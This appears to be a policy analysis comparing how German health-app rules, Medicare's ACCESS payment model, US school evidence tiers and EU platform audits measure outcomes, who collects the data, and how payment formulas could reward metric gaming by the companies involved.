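A German health app must show a benefit before it gets permanent approval, usually in the kind of trial that reviewers rated as having a high risk of bias. Since 1 February 2026, makers of permanently approved apps must also report how the app does in ordinary use. The rules are in Bundesgesetzblatt (the federal law gazette), *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2026). The health ministry's October 2025 draft, Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2025), gives the reasoning and the wording of the questions.

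| What the maker reports | Where the data come from | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes and sessions per week, and how many people quit | The app's logs | April 2027 |
| Satisfaction | Five ratings from 0 to 10, halfway through the treatment | April 2028 |
| Change in health | One question at the end | April 2028 |
| Symptoms | A questionnaire for the patient's condition, at the start and the end | April 2029, according to the draft |

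Makers have been collecting usage data since July 2026, but they don't have to submit any until next spring.

For the health question, patients compare their health with how it was before they started using the app, choosing one of seven answers from "very much worse" to "very much better". The question appears inside the app. Answering is optional, and the maker may remind patients once. The regulator, a federal institute called BfArM, checks whether the figures are plausible and can ask the maker for more information. It publishes the results once an app has had at least 200 users in a quarter.

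The usage rules require more than most companies publish voluntarily. Makers must say how many minutes a week they recommend and justify the number. The averages must include people who quit, so a maker could no longer report only on patients who "used it as recommended".

A gap remains because a patient counts as a user only after first opening the app. Under this rule, the maker of the AI reading tutor in the Stanford trials could leave out pupils who never opened it. In the in-school district, that would raise the reported average use without a helper from 5.2 minutes a week to about 10 minutes (5.2 ÷ 0.53).

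Answers to the health question are much weaker evidence. There is no comparison group, so they include patients who would have recovered anyway. They also rely on patients' memory of how they felt up to three months earlier. The draft calls for results both with and without people who quit or didn't answer, but it has no rule for filling in missing answers.

### A fifth of the price

According to the law firm Covington (2026), German law required from January 2026 that at least 20 percent of what insurers pay for each app depend on the app's performance. App makers and the insurers' national association have to negotiate the formula themselves. An earlier version of the law was also meant to produce such agreements, but according to the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, the two sides never made one.

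A hypothetical example shows how this can turn an in-product metric into revenue. Suppose an app costs €200 per prescription and has 10,000 prescriptions a year, and the contract pays 20 percent of the price, or €400,000, only if at least 60 percent of patients use the app to the end. Under the rules, a patient in a 90-day treatment counts as having quit after three weeks without any use, so someone who taps a notification every 20 days doesn't count as having quit. If better notifications raise the share counted as finishing from 50 to 60 percent, the maker earns the €400,000 whether or not anyone did more of the exercises.

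The notifications might also get some patients to do exercises they had forgotten, which would be worth paying for. The insurer can't tell which effect it is paying for by looking at the share of patients who finished. It could put more weight on the symptom questionnaires, but those come later, and the maker collects them too. A better formula would use records that the maker doesn't control, such as hospital stays, and compare patients with similar people who didn't get the app.

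### Who wanted the German rules, and who didn't

The ministry wants to show how apps perform outside clinical studies, help patients and doctors choose between them, and encourage makers to compete on quality. Insurers also have reason to want better evidence. Of the 74 apps approved in the period they reviewed, only 14 had proof of a benefit when first listed, and 16 later lost their listing because they couldn't prove a benefit. The medical technology association BVMed quotes these figures in a response asking the insurers to delete or reword them, because the law allows makers to supply the proof during a trial period.

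Ten industry associations objected to the rules on the day the gazette published them. In vfa's *Neue DiGA-Verordnung sorgt für mehr Bürokratie statt für bessere Versorgung* (2026), they said that apps are already tested and that the new reports would take money from development without improving care. They would prefer flexible payment models that makers and insurers negotiate. In its draft, the ministry estimated that the reports would cost the whole industry €57,000 a year, plus €183,000 to set up. That may well be too low, but even several times as much would be small compared with a fifth of every app's price. Covington doubts that the reports will improve the apps much, but expects them to decisively affect price negotiations.

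The diagnostics industry association, VDGH, made a better argument in June 2026. It argued in the German parliament's lobbying register that voluntary answers will skew the data, and asked parliament to abolish both the reports and the 20 percent rule (Lobbyregister, 2026). VDGH is right about the questionnaires, but the usage figures don't have this problem because they cover everyone who opens the app. The skew could equally be a reason to have somebody else collect the answers.

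GAIA, which makes the depression program deprexis, opposed the plan but still wanted measurement. In Lobbyregister's *Änderung der Anwendungsbegleitenden Erfolgsmessung für DiGA* (2025), it asked for a version based on outcomes. The German Society of Internal Medicine supported the plan as a source of real-world evidence, according to its entry, Lobbyregister's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2025).

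In its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf zur Zweiten Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2025), a response to an earlier draft of the rules, BVMed asked how patients and doctors would make sense of the published figures. The final rules require BfArM to explain the results and present them in charts. A useful explanation would make clear that a high score doesn't show that the app caused the improvement.

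### Medicare pays for clinical targets

Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, began a ten-year voluntary program called ACCESS in July 2026. It pays organisations a fixed amount per patient for treating chronic conditions using technology such as apps and connected devices. In *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*, Sutton and Shiff (2025), two of the officials in charge, argue that paying for each activity limits innovation and can raise costs. Under ACCESS, an organisation can choose its own methods but gets the full amount only if enough patients reach health targets.

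The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, set out the rules in CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*. Patients join one of four tracks:

| Track | Conditions | What has to improve or stay under control |
|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic | High blood pressure, or two or more of: abnormal blood fats, excess weight, prediabetes | Blood pressure, cholesterol, weight and HbA1c |
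| Heart, kidney and metabolic | Diabetes, chronic kidney disease, artery disease | The same four, plus kidney tests for some patients, which only have to be reported |
| Muscle and joint | Pain lasting more than three months | Pain and function, from a questionnaire; these must improve |
| Behavioural health | Depression, anxiety | PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores; a questionnaire on daily functioning only has to be reported |

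The organisations that earn the payments also submit the data, but CMS gives them less freedom than German makers have. Blood pressure readings must come from an approved cuff that time-stamps and sends them, and nobody may enter them by hand. HbA1c results must come from accredited laboratories or approved testing devices, but patients may report their weight from their own scales. Organisations can't change the wording of a questionnaire or preselect an answer. CMS can audit any value and take back payments.

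At the end of the year, patients in the last two tracks also say how much they have changed overall. CMS uses their answers to work out how large a change in the questionnaire scores has to be before patients notice it, but doesn't base payment on the answers. The German draft uses the same type of question as a health result in its own right.

### How the payment works

CMS pays up to half of the annual amount during the year and withholds the rest until the results are in. In the program's first year, an organisation earns everything if at least 50 percent of its patients meet all their targets. Below that,

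share of full payment = share of patients who met all their targets ÷ 50 percent

with a minimum of half. An organisation with 40 percent success gets 80 percent of the money, and one with 20 percent success gets half, although CMS may remove organisations that do very badly. The threshold will rise in later years.

A patient with an 80 percent chance of meeting each of four unrelated targets has only a 0.8⁴ ≈ 41 percent chance of meeting all four. Real targets are related, since losing weight often lowers blood pressure, so the true chance would probably be higher.

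Payment can also fall if too many patients get overlapping care elsewhere, such as a new physical therapy assessment for back pain that the organisation is already treating. An ACCESS organisation can receive full payment only if at least 90 percent of its patients avoid such care. Other providers bill Medicare for that care, so this is the measure the organisation controls least. CMS applies only the larger of the two deductions.

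### Baseline or comparison group?

CMS sets each target relative to the patient's own starting value. For high blood pressure, its example target is a drop of 10 points in the upper reading or a final result below 130/80. Payment doesn't depend on a comparison group, so CMS can end up paying for improvement that is only regression to the mean.

Suppose a patient's upper reading stays at an average of 145, but submitted values vary around that with a standard deviation of 8. If the patient enrols in a bad week with a reading of 155, the target is 145, and the patient has a 50 percent chance of reaching it a year later without treatment. If the first reading is 145, the target is 135, and the chance is 11 percent. CMS requires each submitted value to be an average of at least three readings, which reduces random error but helps less with a bad week.

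Improvements that come from the usual care of patients' own doctors also count towards payment. If 30 percent of patients would have met all their targets anyway, an organisation that adds nothing earns 60 percent of the full amount. One that raises the share to 50 percent earns the full amount. It gets no extra payment for helping the remaining half of its patients, although CMS will publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how sick its patients were.

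Dropout could also affect payment. CMS calculates the success rate from completed 12-month periods, and an organisation may end a patient's enrolment early if it has lost contact despite good-faith efforts. Suppose 40 of 100 patients meet their targets, and 20 of the other 60 stop answering messages. If those 20 don't count, the success rate rises from 40 to 50 percent and the organisation gets full payment.

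### A randomised trial of the whole program

Medicare will evaluate ACCESS as a whole with much better evidence than it uses for payment. When organisations check whether patients are eligible for a track, CMS randomly assigns some of those patients to a control group, about one in ten in the first year. Patients in the control group can't join that track for 12 months, but they keep all their usual Medicare care. Everyone in both groups was interested enough to reach the eligibility check, so comparing the full groups avoids self-selection.

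The federally funded evaluation will use insurance claims, surveys and other data to compare spending, quality and patients' health. Claims can show hospital stays for both groups, but blood pressure will be harder to compare because the organisations send in readings only for the patients they treat.

By the sample-size formula in the last section, detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 12,500 people in two equal groups, or about 35,000 with a 90:10 split. Medicare might reach 35,000 fairly easily if ACCESS becomes popular, and patients will probably accept a one-in-ten chance of missing out more readily than a one-in-two chance.

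CMS could pay each organisation based on how its patients do compared with its own control group, but the results would be so noisy that payments would depend heavily on luck. For an organisation with 1,000 eligible patients, 100 of them controls, the difference in success rates would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The current rules are more predictable, though they reward some improvement that the organisation didn't cause.

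ACCESS has no outcome results yet. The first 12-month care periods started in July 2026, so none can end before July 2027. CMS may reduce or drop the random assignment in later years. That would be a loss, because the software patients use in 2030 will probably be very different from today's.

### Schools: one good study is enough

The main US law on federal school funding, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, sorts evidence into four tiers.

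| Tier | What a program needs |
|---|---|
| Strong | At least one well-designed randomised trial |
| Moderate | At least one well-designed comparison of similar groups without random assignment |
| Promising | At least one correlational study that adjusts for differences between students |
| Demonstrates a rationale | Research that gives a reason to expect a benefit, and continuing efforts to study the effects |

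To qualify for the top three evidence tiers, a program must have a study that finds a statistically significant benefit. Districts that spend federal improvement money on their weakest schools must choose programs from those tiers.

The law grades evidence by the design of the study and doesn't require an independent evaluator. A company can therefore qualify for the highest tier with a trial it runs itself. It can qualify for the promising tier by comparing heavy users with light users and adjusting for the previous year's scores. Claims about students who "used it as recommended" fit the promising tier well. The tiers also don't account for the developer effect.

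Requiring only one successful trial, however many others fail, favors companies that run many trials. At the usual threshold, a useless program has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a statistically significant benefit in a single trial. In ten trials, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 percent.

The What Works Clearinghouse used to give buyers some protection because its reviewers checked studies against published standards. In February 2025, the Trump administration cancelled 89 contracts at the Education Department's research institute, including work for the Clearinghouse. Layoffs the next month removed most of the institute's staff. The old reviews remained online, but most were written when AI tutors barely existed, so a district choosing one needs newer reviews.

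Universities can do part of this work. In 2017, Johns Hopkins University launched Evidence for ESSA, a free website that rates reading and maths programs by the tiers in the law. Its reviewers exclude results from tests made by a program's developers, though the law doesn't require this. The reviewers still depend on somebody having run a good trial, and a university can't make a company run one.

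### Platforms: access to data and a yearly audit

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year whether their services create serious risks, including to people's mental and physical well-being, and to take steps to reduce them. Outside auditors then check whether the platforms have met their obligations under the law. The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024.

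The platform chooses and pays the auditor. The law limits this conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the result and excluding firms that have recently sold the platform certain other services. But even a strict auditor mostly checks compliance. A platform can pass by assessing its risks properly and acting on them, without anyone measuring whether its recommendations make people better off.

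Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for data that platforms don't publish if they need it to study these risks. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A national regulator decides on each application. This is often Ireland's regulator, because many of the companies have their European headquarters there. Researchers can ask for the results of A/B tests, for example, which would show what a company learned when it changed its feed.

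This partly solves the problem with Meta's 2020 election research, which depended on the company's permission. A platform can still object that sharing certain data would reveal trade secrets or weaken security, but it no longer makes the final decision. The law doesn't let researchers change anyone's feed, though, and it doesn't require platforms to ask users whether their time was well spent. If a company has only ever measured engagement in its A/B tests, outsiders will get only engagement data.

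Enforcement has started with publicly visible data, which platforms must also share with researchers. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to this data too difficult. In December, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access.

### Who pays for independence?

| Scheme | Who measures | What depends on the result | Who pays for the outside check | What nobody has to measure |
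|---|---|---|---|---|
| German apps | The maker | Part of the price | The regulator, partly from makers' fees | How patients would have done without the app |
| ACCESS payments | The organisation that treats the patient | Up to half the payment | Medicare | How much of the improvement each organisation caused |
| ACCESS evaluation | Evaluators, with federal funding | The case for continuing the program | Medicare | The effect of each organisation's software |
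| US school tiers | Anyone, including the maker | Access to some federal money | Often nobody | Whether the current version works |
| EU platform audits | An auditor | Possible action by regulators | The platform | Whether users are better off |
| EU data access | Researchers, from the platform's data | Nothing directly | Usually the researchers' funders | Anything the platform didn't record |

Germany's health ministry estimated that the new reports and other changes would cost the regulator only €79,000 a year. That might pay for one person to look for implausible numbers, but it won't pay for anyone to contact patients who stopped using an app.

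Insurers could fix this fairly cheaply. The app in the invented example has sales of €2 million a year, so a levy of 1 percent would raise €20,000. If an interview costs €40, that would pay for a survey firm hired by the regulator to call 500 patients chosen at random from the prescription records, including those who quit or never opened the app. The maker would pay, but it wouldn't choose the firm, the questions or the patients. The EU already funds part of its supervision of large platforms by charging the companies a fee.

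A levy would do less to provide the missing comparison group. An insurer could create one by offering a new app to a random half of the patients who ask for it in the first year, as Medicare does with a smaller control group. This would cost little, but some patients would have to wait for an app that might help them.
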